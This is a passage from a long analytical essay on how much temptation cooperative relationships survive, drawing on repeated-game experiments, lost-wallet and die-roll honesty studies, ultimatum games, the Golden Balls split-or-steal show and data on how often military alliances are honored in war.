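How much temptation cooperation can survive also depends on how people punish cheating. In the pooled experiments, most players seemed to always defect, play grim trigger, or play tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last choice. Tit for tat is a weaker deterrent than grim trigger because a cheater can restore cooperation by cooperating for one round while the partner defects. With the payoffs Duffy and colleagues used, tit for tat makes cooperation worthwhile only if δ is at least 0.75, compared with 0.5 for grim trigger.

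Players become more patient with bad outcomes when these may be accidents. In an experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, the computer reversed each choice with a probability of one in eight, and players saw only the resulting choices, not what their partners had intended. Many waited for two or three bad outcomes before retaliating, or went back to cooperating after a period of punishment. By the survey's count, about 74 percent of players followed such lenient or forgiving plans, compared with 47 percent when there were no errors. Leniency prevents a single accident from destroying a good relationship, much as some cartels tolerated small breaches.

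Punishment by a whole community works less well in the laboratory. Duffy and Ochs (2009) put people in groups of six or 14 and gave them a new anonymous partner every round. In theory, cooperation could survive if anyone who met a defector defected on everyone else, because the defections would eventually spread back to the original defector. But cooperation fell to about the level expected in games played only once, while it rose slightly among fixed pairs. Telling players about their partners' past conduct helped in some experiments. Macaulay's purchasing agents could punish a defector more directly because they knew which firms they were gossiping about.

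### Small sums and short relationships

In the 2011 experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette, a point was worth 0.6 cents, so the largest temptation was about 11 cents. The students earned $25.95 on average over many such decisions. A person who would not betray a partner for 11 cents might do so for $10,000, while someone who tries defecting for a few cents might be much more careful with a real business. These experiments cannot test the theoretical prediction that multiplying every payoff by 1,000 changes nothing for players who care only about average earnings.

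The temptations are also small compared with what the relationships earn. The largest in the whole pooled set was 2.57 times one round's surplus, whereas the parts supplier's $150,000 offer equals 100 months of surplus if each month is worth $1,500. Experimenters have mostly crossed the breaking point by lowering the chance of another round, not by increasing the temptation. The theory treats these changes as equivalent, but people may not, because an exceptional offer attracts attention while a slightly lower chance of another round is easy to overlook.

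The relationships were brief, lasting 3.12 rounds on average in the pooled games, and the players were usually anonymous strangers with no shared customers, friends or history. These conditions isolate the effect of future payoffs, but they leave out much of what a long relationship might add, such as loyalty or fear of embarrassment. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether twenty years of trade would help a partner resist a large offer.

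How researchers create an uncertain future can also affect the results. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) compared several methods, including one that guarantees some rounds but makes each worth less than the one before. With every method, people cooperated more when cooperation could be an equilibrium, but the size of the difference varied. The direction of such effects is therefore more reliable than any exact cooperation rate.

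### Temptations that change from round to round

In nearly all these experiments, the payoffs stayed the same throughout a match, so a player who had resisted the temptation in one round faced the same temptation in the next. Experiments on starting small change the stakes, but few experiments vary the temptation randomly within one relationship. The closest test is Rojas's working paper *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, which is based on Rotemberg and Saloner's theory of cartels in booms.

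Rojas paired students for a whole session and let each student send the other a message from a short list before play began. In each round, demand had a 20 percent chance of being high, a 60 percent chance of being medium and a 20 percent chance of being low. In one treatment, the players saw the level of demand before choosing whether to cooperate by limiting their output. The table gives the temptation in experimental dollars, ten of which were worth one US dollar. Rojas designed version A so that the temptation would exceed the breaking point only when demand was high, and version B so that it never would.

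| Demand | Temptation, A | Both cooperated, A | Temptation, B | Both cooperated, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 17 | 42% | 12 | 65% |
| Medium | 5 | 52% | 3.5 | 70% |
| Low | 1.4 | 58% | 1 | 76% |

Cooperation fell in booms but usually recovered afterwards. In version A, both players defected in 42 percent of booms, while one defected on a cooperating partner in only 16 percent. One-sided defection was slightly more common at other times. Both players could see the boom coming, and many seem to have expected their partner to defect, as in Rotemberg and Saloner's price wars.

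When players learned the level of demand only after choosing, they could not choose to defect only in booms. In version A, the rate of mutual cooperation over all rounds was 59 percent under this condition, compared with 51 percent when players knew demand in advance. In version B, where even a boom should not have tempted them to defect, the rate was 71 percent in both conditions.

Harrington, discussing the paper at a Federal Trade Commission conference, called its support for Rotemberg and Saloner solid. That seems too strong for this version of the experiment. Cooperation was 16.0 percentage points lower under high demand than under low demand in version A, but it was also 10.4 points lower in version B, where the theory predicts no difference. Only 24 pairs played each version with advance knowledge of demand.

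The breaking point in version A was also much higher than intended for most of the session. Rojas calculated it as about 16 using a continuation probability of 0.75, but that probability applied only after 30 guaranteed rounds. When the first boom came in round six, the players could expect about 27 more rounds. Each would have lost about 144 if cooperation had ended for good, far more than the 17 they could gain by defecting. Those who defected were therefore reacting to a large immediate gain even though it was worth less than their future cooperation.

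The published article, *The Role of Demand Information and Monitoring on Tacit Collusion* (Rojas 2012), reports a stronger result. Collusion fell dramatically when players expected unusually large demand and returned to high levels otherwise. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, these games ended at random, possibly after one round, so they are not affected in the same way by the long run of guaranteed rounds that complicates the working paper. This is the best laboratory evidence that people who cooperate under small temptations may defect when they face a larger one.

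A history of cooperation may also help a relationship survive somewhat more temptation than the theory allows. Kloosterman (2025), in *Cooperation in stochastic games*, studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a random element that made beliefs about the future important. Experienced players cooperated more in the treatments where those beliefs favoured cooperation. But Kloosterman found stronger evidence that players responded to past play, sometimes continuing to cooperate when equilibrium play required them to stop.

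In *Dynamic Incentives and Markov Perfection*, Vespa and Wilson (2015) also let the game move between two states, but mainly to study which equilibrium people choose. Even in Rojas's working paper, the largest temptation was worth only about three rounds of average surplus, and players knew from the start that booms would come. None of these experiments gave a pair of players a long run of small temptations followed by one unexpected offer worth dozens of rounds.

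## Honesty and reciprocity when more money is at stake

Many people return lost wallets, report a losing die roll when no one can check it, and share a prize with a stranger. A self-interested person would not, because when two people will never meet again, the breaking point of any agreement between them is zero, and any gain is enough reason to cheat. If people are just as honest in a long relationship, it can survive a larger temptation than its surplus alone would allow. How much larger depends on whether they stay honest as the sums grow.

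### Why a fixed moral cost implies a price

Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017), in *Incentives and cheating*, assume that each person has a fixed cost of lying, C, measured in money, and lies when the gain is larger than C. Someone with a C of zero lies whenever it pays, someone with an infinite C never lies, and everyone else lies if the gain is large enough. When Kajackaite and Gneezy asked a seminar audience of more than 100 people which kind they were, all but one said they would lie if the benefit outweighed the cost.

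A moral cost of this kind raises the breaking point of a relational contract:

D ≤ δs/(1 − δ) + C.

Suppose the parts supplier earns a surplus of only $100 a month from the manufacturer and has a monthly δ of 0.95. The future business is worth $1,900, so a supplier that cared only about profit would divert a shipment for an extra $6,000. If its owner would pay $5,000 to avoid breaking her word, the breaking point rises to $6,900 and she delivers. Her scruples make her dependable in ordinary months, but she would still accept the offer worth an extra $150,000.

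Guilt may also grow with the gain. If it grows in proportion, the size of the stakes doesn't affect whether a person cheats. Someone who feels 80 cents' worth of guilt for every dollar she takes will cheat a stranger at any stakes, and someone who feels $1.20 worth never will. If guilt grows faster than the gain, people may cheat for small sums and stay honest for large ones. For example, if taking D dollars causes guilt worth D²/20 dollars, a person would cheat for $10, which causes $5 worth of guilt, but not for $50, which causes $125 worth.

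Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008) argued that people cheat only as far as they can still think of themselves as honest. They paid participants for each puzzle the participants said they had solved. According to Kajackaite and Gneezy's summary, people exaggerated a little when a puzzle paid 10 or 50 cents, but not when it paid $2.50 or $5. One possible explanation is that people find it harder to think of themselves as honest after taking a larger sum.

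Concern for the victim does not have this effect by itself. Someone who minds a stranger's loss of a dollar as much as losing 30 cents of her own still comes out 70 cents ahead for every dollar she takes, so her reason to take the money grows stronger as the amount increases.

### Lost wallets

In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) tested these predictions by handing in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries. At the counter of a bank, theatre, post office, hotel or public office, a research assistant said he had found the wallet around the corner and left it with an employee. Each wallet was a transparent card case holding a grocery list, a key and business cards with the owner's email address. Some held no money and others held the equivalent of $13.45, adjusted for local purchasing power. The researchers then waited up to 100 days for the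 employee to email the owner.

Employees reported 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with it. The rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries, and it did not fall by a statistically significant amount in any country. The researchers also tried a larger sum in the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland.

| Money in the wallet | Share reported in the three countries |
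|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| $13.45 | 61% |
| $94.15 | 72% |

Concern for the owner cannot explain this pattern. Suppose an employee minds each dollar the owner loses as much as losing 30 cents herself. The key is worth $50 to the owner, and the employee would pay $2 to avoid writing the email. She would return the wallet if it held $13.45 but keep it if it held more than about $19. She would be more willing to return a fuller wallet only if some other reason to return it grew by more than 70 cents' worth for each extra dollar.

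Cohn and colleagues call this other deterrent theft aversion, the dislike of seeing oneself as a thief. In surveys in the same three countries, people said keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. Concern for the owner mattered too. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with a key than one with the same money but no key, although the key was worthless to them.

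Security cameras, onlookers and differences between American states' lost-property laws did not explain the result, so fear of punishment was probably not the main reason. The wallets the researchers collected still held more than 98 percent of their money, so employees were not emptying them before returning them. The result was not widely expected. A sample of 299 people predicted that Americans would report 73 percent of the empty wallets and 55 percent of those with $94.15. The average prediction of 279 academic economists was 69 percent for the empty wallets and 66 percent for the fullest.

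Shaul Shalvi, who wrote a commentary on the study for *Science*, told Scientific American that finding the same pattern in 38 of 40 countries made the result very clear and robust. It is less clear how far the result applies to other temptations. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas ethics site, points out that the person handing in the wallet seemed to have decided not to keep the money, which may have prompted the employee to be honest too. This cue was probably stronger when there was more money to give up.

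An empty wallet also offers no temptation to steal. An employee who ignored one just avoided writing an email, so part of the rise from 46 to 61 percent may show only that people make more effort when the owner has more to lose. And $94.15 was less than a day's gross pay for a median British worker in 2009.

The average reporting rate can rise with the amount of money even if the money makes some people dishonest. Different employees received different wallets, so nobody knows what any one of them would have done with another amount. Employees failed to report 28 percent of the wallets with $94.15. Some of those employees might have ignored an empty wallet too, but as many as 28 percent of all employees might have reported an empty wallet and not one with $94.15.

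### Die rolls that no one can check

In laboratory tests of honesty, people usually roll a die in private and are paid according to the number they report. The experimenter cannot tell who lied but can see whether the group reported more winning numbers than chance would produce. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, who introduced the method in 2013, tripled the top payment from 5 to 15 Swiss francs and found no significant change in the share of liars. In a 2016 working paper, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond combined many such experiments and found almost no increase in the average report when the stakes rose 500-fold. Their comparison relied largely on data that Kajackaite and Gneezy were about to publish, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

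Kajackaite and Gneezy suspected that larger prizes made people more afraid of being found out. They recruited 1,200 participants at a laboratory in San Diego, with 75 for each combination of game and prize. In the standard game, a participant won $1, $5, $20 or $50 by reporting a die roll of 5. In the "mind game," the participant first thought of a number, then rolled the die and won by reporting that the two matched. No one could prove such a report false, even with a hidden camera. A third version added a second player to the mind game, who received the prize if the first reported no match. Honest participants would win 16.7 percent of the time in every version.

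| Prize | Reported a 5 | Reported a match | Reported a match at another player's expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 25% | 32% | 28% |
| $5 | 29% | 47% | 29% |
| $20 | 33% | 41% | 49% |
| $50 | 23% | 49% | 49% |

In the standard game, the size of the prize had no clear effect on lying, and at $50 winning reports were no longer clearly more common than they would be if everyone were honest. In both mind games, people lied more as the prize grew. Kajackaite and Gneezy explain the difference by adding to their model a fear of exposure that grows faster than the prize. A student offered $50 for reporting a 5 may wonder whether the experimenters can check.

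They did not measure this fear directly. People may also find it easier to persuade themselves that they had been thinking of a 4 than that a die showed a 5. Kajackaite and Gneezy argue that self-deception cannot explain why lying increased with the prize, but a larger prize gives people more reason to deceive themselves.

Abeler and colleagues (2014) telephoned a representative sample of Germans, asked them to toss a coin at home and paid them according to the result they reported. They found very little cheating, although only the participant could see the coin. *Eliciting dishonesty in online experiments* (2024) reports, however, that observability has a particularly strong effect in online games and can hide differences between treatments that a mind game can reveal.

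Harm to another person made surprisingly little difference in San Diego. Participants were less likely to claim a $5 prize at another player's expense, but almost half claimed a prize of $20 or $50 on those terms. This fits with people weighing a stranger's loss less heavily than their own gain. It does not necessarily conflict with the wallet results, because the wallet owner had a name and a lost key, whereas the other player had only missed out on a prize.

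People also respond to incentives in deception games, in which one player sends another a true or false message about which choice pays more. The rules offer a false message as a move, so lying may seem less like breaking a rule. In an experiment by Gibson and colleagues (2013), participants played a chief executive who reported a company's earnings and knew that a false report was legal. The share who lied rose from 18 to 79 percent as telling the truth became more expensive, though it never cost more than 1.2 Swiss francs. Each participant faced several payoffs in turn, which may have drawn attention to the differences.

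### The people who switch

In the basic mind game, an average of 32 percent of participants reported a match for $1 and 49 percent did for $50. These averages overstate how many people lied, because some participants really had a match. If everyone who had a match reported it, about 18 percent of those without one lied for $1 and about 39 percent lied for $50. If we also assume that anyone who would lie for $1 would lie for $50, then about 20 percent of participants would have lied for $50 but not for $1, and about 61 percent would not have lied for either amount.

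These shares imply that about one in four of the people who would tell the truth when a lie paid $1 would lie for $50, so a small test may reveal little about how people act when more money is at stake. These people need not be strategic deceivers who wait for high stakes, because each person made only one decision and had no reputation to build. But the estimate is rough. With 75 people at each prize, the share of people who would lie for $50 but not for $1 could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 39 percent.

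Small groups also make it easy to miss an effect. If a larger prize raised the share of winning reports from 25 to 35 percent, an experiment with 75 people in each group would usually fail to detect it. Opposite reactions can cancel out too. If ten people in a hundred start to lie when the prize rises and another ten stop because they fear being checked, the average stays the same even though a fifth of the group has changed its behaviour.

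Hilbig and Thielmann (2017) therefore observed the same people at different stakes, in two experiments with repeated die-roll reports and incentives of more than €100. The size of the incentive did affect honesty. They attribute earlier failures to find this effect partly to small payoffs and partly to comparisons between different people. Repeated reports help distinguish someone who always lies from someone who lies only above a certain sum. A single report of a lucky roll is weak evidence of lying, but a long series of them for the largest prizes is hard to explain by chance. However, participants who know that the experimenter will see a whole series of reports may worry more about exposure.

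### Rejecting an unfair offer

Relational contracts also depend on people being willing to punish a breach, even when punishment costs them money. Economists study this willingness with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often reject offers below 20 to 30 percent of the total.

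Rejecting the same percentage costs more when the total is larger. Turning down a fifth of $10 costs $2, while turning down a fifth of $10,000 costs $2,000. A responder who would pay up to $50 to punish an unfair proposer would reject the $2 offer and accept the $2,000 one. A person with a fixed desire to punish will therefore put up with being cheated when punishing would cost too much, just as a person with a fixed reluctance to cheat will cheat when the gain is large enough.

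In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues tested this in eight villages in Meghalaya, in north-east India, where a research budget goes much further than in a rich country. Proposers divided 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 rupees, or about $0.41 to $410. Proposers usually offer 40 to 50 percent, which reveals little about who would reject a low offer, so the researchers had to encourage lower ones.

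Responders became less likely to reject the same proportional offer as the stakes grew, and the paper's abstract reports that rejection rates approached zero. According to the blog post *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), responders rejected only one of 24 offers at the largest stakes, which were about a year's income. With so few offers, the true rejection rate could still be as high as 20 percent. Andersen and colleagues also randomly assigned whether players started with some money. They found no significant effect, though players who started with nothing rejected offers somewhat less often.

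This is a problem for relational contracts in which punishing a partner would also badly hurt the punisher. A manufacturer that would drop a supplier over a late shipment of screws may put up with much worse from the only supplier of a vital part. A partner who knows this has less reason to fear punishment for a large breach than the self-enforcement constraint implies.

### Giving and trusting

Proposers might offer a smaller share when the total is large, because giving the same share then costs them more. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) tested this by combining 31 studies with 3,233 participants. It included the dictator game, in which the other player cannot reject the offer, so a proposer has no selfish reason to give anything. Dictators still give away about 28 percent on average.

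Larney and colleagues measured the effect of higher stakes in standard deviations, which allows comparison between studies. Higher stakes lowered offers by 0.02 standard deviations in the ultimatum game, which is practically nothing, and by 0.14 in the dictator game. If offers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen dictator with high stakes would give a smaller share than one with low stakes about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if stakes had no effect.

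A proposer with a large sum in the ultimatum game has more to gain by offering less, but also more to lose if the responder rejects the offer. These motives may roughly cancel, so the result does not show that proposers are equally kind at all stakes. In dictator games, where the recipient cannot reject the offer, giving fell somewhat as stakes rose, and it fell by more when the difference between the low and high stakes was larger. The average of 0.14 may therefore understate the effect of a very large change, because many of the experiments compared modest sums. One compared $5 with $10.

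Evidence on trust is thinner. In a trust game, the first player sends money to a second, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second decides how much to send back. Larney and colleagues cite Johansson-Stenman, Mahmud and Martinsson (2005), who found that first players' offers fell significantly as the stakes rose. People may expect a partner to be less honest with a large sum, or they may be unwilling to risk several weeks' pay on a partner they trust as much as before. In either case, the offers don't show whether second players would repay that trust at high stakes.

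In public goods games, each member of a group decides how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. Kocher, Martinsson and Visser (2008) found that the stakes affected neither contributions nor the punishment of members who gave little. The result in Meghalaya was different, but the sums there were much larger than in most experiments.

### Splitting a television jackpot

Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*, studied far larger temptations on the British television show *Golden Balls*. At the end of each episode, two contestants who had met on the show secretly chose whether to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, they shared it equally. If only one stole, that person took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. A contestant whose partner split therefore faced a temptation of half the jackpot.

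The data cover 574 contestants between 2007 and 2009. The median jackpot was £4,300 and the average £13,416, when median gross earnings in Britain were £397 a week. About one contestant in five was deciding over more than a year's median pay. Overall, 53 percent chose to split. The rate was 73 percent for jackpots of up to £500 and fell to about 45 percent as the jackpots grew. Van den Assem and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the rate was flat above £1,500.

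Context seems to have affected what contestants regarded as a large sum, so this pattern doesn't necessarily mean that many had a fixed price of a few hundred pounds and few had one between about £750 and £50,000. Before the draw that set the final jackpot, the host announced the highest amount it could reach, which averaged about £51,000. In the early episodes, doubling that maximum raised the estimated chance of splitting by more than 12 percentage points for the same actual jackpot. The effect disappeared in later episodes, when contestants could have learned from watching the show what a typical jackpot was.

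Van den Assem and colleagues use the term "big peanuts" for sums that seem small only next to much larger ones. A contestant who expected £40,000 and is left with £400 may see little point in stealing it on television, though £400 would be a very large temptation in a laboratory experiment. The size of a temptation may therefore depend partly on what a person is used to or had hoped for, and models that assume a fixed moral cost leave this out.

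The flat rate at high stakes is also less certain than it looks, because only 38 contestants played for more than £50,000. The true rate could plausibly be 15 percentage points higher or lower. In the largest game, worth £100,150, a trainee accountant stole the whole jackpot from a debt collector who had chosen to split.

Unlike the mind game, *Golden Balls* was public. Contestants may have split to avoid looking greedy to friends and employers, in which case they did have future relationships to protect. Others may have stolen to avoid looking foolish. A contestant who expected the other to steal would get nothing whether she split or stole, so she could appear generous without giving up any money.

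Promises remained informative despite the large sums. Contestants could talk to their opponent just before choosing, and 53 percent explicitly promised to split. Those who promised were about 31 percentage points more likely to split than those who did not. Contestants also seemed to repay unkindness. In earlier rounds, players voted to remove one another from the show, and the 28 finalists whose opponent had voted against them were about 21 percentage points less likely to split. Ideas of fairness also affected bargaining on a different high-stakes show, in which three contestants negotiated over unequal shares of a jackpot. Van Dolder, van den Assem and colleagues (2015) found in *Standing united or falling divided?* that contestants who had contributed more to the jackpot claimed more and took more home.

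Researchers who studied similar American and Dutch shows did not find that cooperation fell as the stakes rose, and on the Dutch show there was some evidence that it increased. Contestants built up the jackpot by answering trivia questions, so those who played for the most money may have differed from the others in education or income. On *Golden Balls*, chance largely determined the jackpot, which makes comparisons between stakes more reliable. Van den Assem and van Dolder, in *Coöperatie in spelshows*, review five studies of such programmes and recommend using them alongside laboratory experiments, because the two methods have different weaknesses.

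### Sums large enough to change a life

The largest *Golden Balls* jackpot equalled nearly five years of median British pay, so stealing it was worth about two and a half years' pay more than sharing it. Researchers can rarely afford such large prizes themselves. Van den Assem and colleagues calculate that running the show as an experiment would have cost them £2.8 million in prizes alone.

The Indian villagers also played for about a year's income, but a responder who was offered a fifth of it stood to lose only two or three months' income by refusing. She was choosing whether to accept an unfair share, not whether to betray someone who trusted her. The experiments that measure dishonesty most directly used much smaller amounts. The extra $150,000 in the supplier's example is 3,000 times the largest prize in the mind game, and Kajackaite and Gneezy did not claim to know what people would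 do even for $500.

Giving in to a temptation can also change someone's life by preventing a loss. A supplier may divert a shipment to avoid bankruptcy, and an employee may steal to keep her home. In these experiments, the money at stake was always a windfall, so participants who stayed honest were no poorer than before.

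## Military alliances when the obligation comes due

A government that keeps a promise to defend an ally may lose thousands of soldiers and still lose the war. No court can order it to fight, and the obligation may come due once in fifty years or never, so neither side learns much from earlier occasions. In the meantime, the allies consult each other and hold joint exercises, which cost very little compared with a war.

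In a military alliance, the temptation is the cost a government avoids by staying out of a war. Suppose an alliance gives a government a surplus of 10 a year and its annual δ is 0.95, so the future of the alliance is worth 190. If the government stays out, it loses the 190 in any case, because its partner will either be conquered or survive and end the alliance. If it fights, it keeps the 190 only if the partner survives. With a 60 percent chance of that, the government will fight only if the war costs it no more than 114. With a 20 percent chance, the limit is 38, so the government is most tempted to abandon the partner that most needs help. These limits are higher if staying out would make other allies trust the government less.

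### How researchers decide whether a promise was kept

*Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023) describes the usual method. Researchers take a list of wars between states and check which alliances the warring states belonged to. They then read each treaty to see whether the war triggered it, a condition lawyers call the *casus foederis*. A promise to help against one named enemy does not apply when a different country attacks. Each treaty that a war triggers counts as a separate case, so one war can produce several.

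Researchers code a promise as honored if the ally fought on its partner's side, or stayed neutral where the treaty asked only for that. They code it as violated if the ally sent no help or fought against its partner. *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann 2018) uses data in which a conflict counts as a war only if it causes at least 500 battle deaths within 12 months, and a state counts as a participant only if it contributes at least 1,000 troops or suffers at least 100 battle deaths. A government that promised to fight, but sends only weapons, money and 900 soldiers and loses fewer than 100 of them, is therefore coded as having violated its promise.

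### Why the estimates differ so much

The first statistical studies found that states honored their alliances in only about a quarter of cases. Sabrosky (1980) reported 27 percent for 1816 to 1965, and Siverson and King (1980) reported 23 percent. But Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, put the figure at 74.5 percent for 1816 to 1944.

The same behavior by governments could produce these different results. The early studies counted how often states joined their allies in war, while Leeds and her colleagues counted how often states did what their treaties promised. Many treaties required only consultation or neutrality, and others applied only to certain enemies or regions. Suppose 100 states have an ally at war, and 36 of them had promised to fight in a war of that kind. If 27 of those 36 fight and no other state does, 27 percent of the allies have joined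 the war, but 75 percent of those obliged to fight have done so.

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann applied the newer method to a longer period, from 1816 to 2003, and found that states kept 50 percent of their commitments overall and 41 percent of those in defence pacts. Storm counts 102 occasions in their data when a war tested an alliance, nearly all involving a promise of defence. The 41 percent rate therefore implies that allies kept 42 of these promises. They kept only six of the 43 that fell due from 1945 onwards, which implies that they kept 36 of the 59 that fell due earlier.

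The most recent estimate, from *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025), is that allies fulfilled about two thirds of the alliances that wars invoked over two hundred years. The paper updates the data and tries several coding rules.

| Study | Period | What it counts | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | Alliances of states at war | 27% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | Commitments that a war triggered | 74.5% |
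| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Commitments that a war triggered | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–1944 | Defence alliances only | 61% (36 of 59) |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1945–2003 | Defence alliances only | 14% (6 of 43) |
| Chiba and colleagues | About 200 years | Alliances that a war invoked | About two thirds |

These rates don't show how much difference a treaty made, because a state with a strong interest in a war might have fought anyway. *Alliance treaty obligations and war intervention* (2016) offers a better comparison by including states that had promised nothing. It examines every state's decision to join or stay out of 95 wars and finds that, after controlling for other influences, different kinds of treaty obligation changed those decisions in the expected directions. A promise can therefore influence a government's decision even in a period when governments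 break most of the promises that fall due.

### What the treaties required

In 1971 India and Pakistan fought over the independence of Bangladesh. Both Pakistan and the United States belonged to the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, and Berkemeier and Fuhrmann code that alliance as violated. But the treaty limited the American obligation to communist aggression, so Storm argues that an Indian attack did not trigger it. Storm still counts the war as a test of American reliability, because the United States had made a separate agreement with Pakistan in 1959.

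Even when an attack clearly triggers a treaty, the required response may be unclear. Under their treaty of 1954, the United States and Taiwan each promised to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes." The treaty did not specify how, when or on what scale. In August 1958 mainland China began shelling Kinmen and Matsu, small islands just off its coast that held a third of Taiwan's forces. The bombardment killed 489 of Taiwan's soldiers and cut off the garrisons' supplies for a time.

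The United States sent artillery and air-to-air missiles, which helped Taiwan's pilots win a series of air battles. American forces escorted Taiwan's supply boats and landed three howitzers on Kinmen that could fire nuclear shells. By late September the supply crisis was over, and in October China declared a ceasefire on condition that the escorts stopped. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann code the American promise as violated because the United States did not enter the fighting as a party to the war, but a Taiwanese official could reasonably have concluded that the alliance had worked.

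Storm reviewed all ten cases since 1945 in which an American defence alliance faced a war. In five, either the treaty did not oblige the United States to fight or the United States was the country that needed help. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann code the other five as violations. Two of these come from the Football War of 1969 between El Salvador and Honduras. Both countries belonged to the same two alliances with the United States, so the United States could not have defended one without fighting the other.

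The treaty that Russia and North Korea signed in June 2024 is more demanding than the American ones. Under Article 4, if an armed invasion puts one country in a state of war, the other must provide military and other assistance without delay and with all the means it has. Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region that August. By the end of the year North Korea had sent more than 10,000 soldiers, according to American and South Korean estimates, and in April 2025 it confirmed the deployment and cited Article 4.

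North Korea's deployment is well above the usual threshold of 1,000 troops, so a researcher who thinks its treaty with Russia applied would code the treaty as honored. But whether it applied is disputable. The relevant article refers to the right of self-defense in the United Nations Charter, and Ukraine entered Kursk while defending itself against a Russian invasion. The first North Korean soldiers also arrived before the treaty took effect in December 2024. A researcher who thinks the treaty did not apply would leave the case out, even though North Korea did what the treaty describes.

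Saudi Arabia and Pakistan signed a mutual defence agreement in September 2025. They announced that aggression against either would count as aggression against both, but did not publish the text. When Pakistani and Afghan forces fought along their border the next month, Saudi Arabia called for restraint and did not join in. This does not establish a breach, because the announcement did not define aggression or say how either country would have to respond, and Pakistan and Afghanistan blamed each other for the fighting.

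### The drop after 1945

Some of the fall from 61 to 14 percent comes from a few related cases rather than a general collapse in good faith. Chiba and colleagues attribute the lower reliability of multilateral alliances (those with many members) after 1945 to a small number of such cases. In Storm's list of Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's cases, for example, the 44 entries for the period (one more than the total given in the text) come from only 20 wars. The Arab League's treaty appears seven times, always as a violation. One of those entries is for the Iraq War of 2003, when keeping the promise would have meant fighting the United States.

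Removing the multilateral treaties does not restore the earlier rate, however. The list labels 14 entries as multilateral, and allies violated all of them. They honored six of the other 30, or 20 percent. Some of the remaining violations were also very different from a failure to send help. In 1956, for example, the Soviet Union invaded Hungary, which it had promised to defend.

Governments may also have chosen less reliable partners. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* finds that states with a poor record as allies tend to be in alliances with many members. A state that expects some of its allies to stay out of a war can protect itself by having more of them. On this view, if members of multilateral alliances often fail to meet their obligations, that partly reflects who joins, and members may never have expected everyone to fight.

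The method also covers a smaller share of recent alliances. According to Storm, wars tested 53 percent of the defence alliances active before 1945 but only 19 percent of those active later. The data include no test of NATO, the alliance between the United States, Canada and many European countries. Its members have invoked their mutual defence clause once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the data exclude that case because the attackers were not a state. With so few tests, an error in a single case can noticeably change the rate of honored promises. A later version of the war data counts New Zealand as a participant in the Korean War, which would turn one violation into an honored promise and raise the rate from 14 to 16 percent.

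### Which states break their promises

Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, tried to explain why governments broke roughly 25 percent of their alliance promises between 1816 and 1944. Alliances are burdensome to form, so theorists had argued that a government would seldom sign one it did not mean to keep. Leeds therefore looked for changes since the signing, or conditions that made a breach less damaging to the state that committed it. States were much more likely to break a treaty if their power or their way of making policy had changed. Major powers and non-democracies also broke more treaties.

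These results fit the self-enforcement constraint fairly well. A state that has grown stronger may no longer need its partner, which lowers the surplus, and one that has grown weaker may find the same war a heavier burden. A new regime may care about different enemies. In each case the government breaks a promise that it or its predecessor may have made sincerely. A major power also has less future surplus at risk, because it can expect smaller states to keep wanting its protection even after it fails to defend one of them.

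Long's *A Winning Proposition?* builds on Leeds's argument to study how a state's past performance in war affects whether its allies come to its aid. In the example at the start of this section, past defeats would matter because they lower the chance that help will save the partner.

The finding about democracies is less secure. Nieman and Gibler, writing about doubts within NATO, argue that a state's reliability as an ally depends on its strategic environment, not on democracy or shared values. Two neighbours facing the same enemy have good reason to fight together under any system of government. Democracies also tend to limit their promises to specific conditions under which their leaders expect to be willing to fight, so they may keep a larger share of their promises partly because they promise less. Coffee mills that sold at an indexed price had clean records for a similar reason.

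### Attackers choose which promises to test

The supplier in the earlier examples did not control when another buyer would make a high offer. In an alliance, the test comes from an enemy who has studied it and would rather not fight both members. Formal models in which an alliance can discourage an attack include Smith's *Alliance Formation and War* (1995) and Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). According to Fearon, a government can make a commitment believable either by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break or by spending money in advance, for example by stationing troops abroad.

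Suppose an attacker gains 10 if the victim's ally stays out and loses 20 if the ally fights. Let r be the chance that the ally fights. Attacking is worthwhile if 10(1 − r) is greater than 20r, which means r must be below one third. An attacker who can judge r accurately will never test an alliance more reliable than that. If the prize rises from 10 to 60 and the loss stays the same, the limit rises to 75 percent, so attackers will test more reliable alliances when the prize is larger. But an attacker would need a prize of more than 180 to take on an ally that is 90 percent certain to fight.

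Attackers sometimes misjudge and strike a state with a firm ally. Consider a hypothetical set of 1,000 alliances, 800 firm and 200 weak, in which firm allies would fight 90 percent of the time and weak ones 10 percent. If attackers struck at random, allies would keep 74 percent of their promises. If attackers instead struck 40 percent of the states with weak allies and 2.5 percent of those with firm ones, allies would keep 26 percent.

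| | Firm alliances | Weak alliances | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Promises that allies would keep if every alliance faced a test | 720 | 20 | 740 (74%) |
| Attacks | 20 | 80 | 100 |
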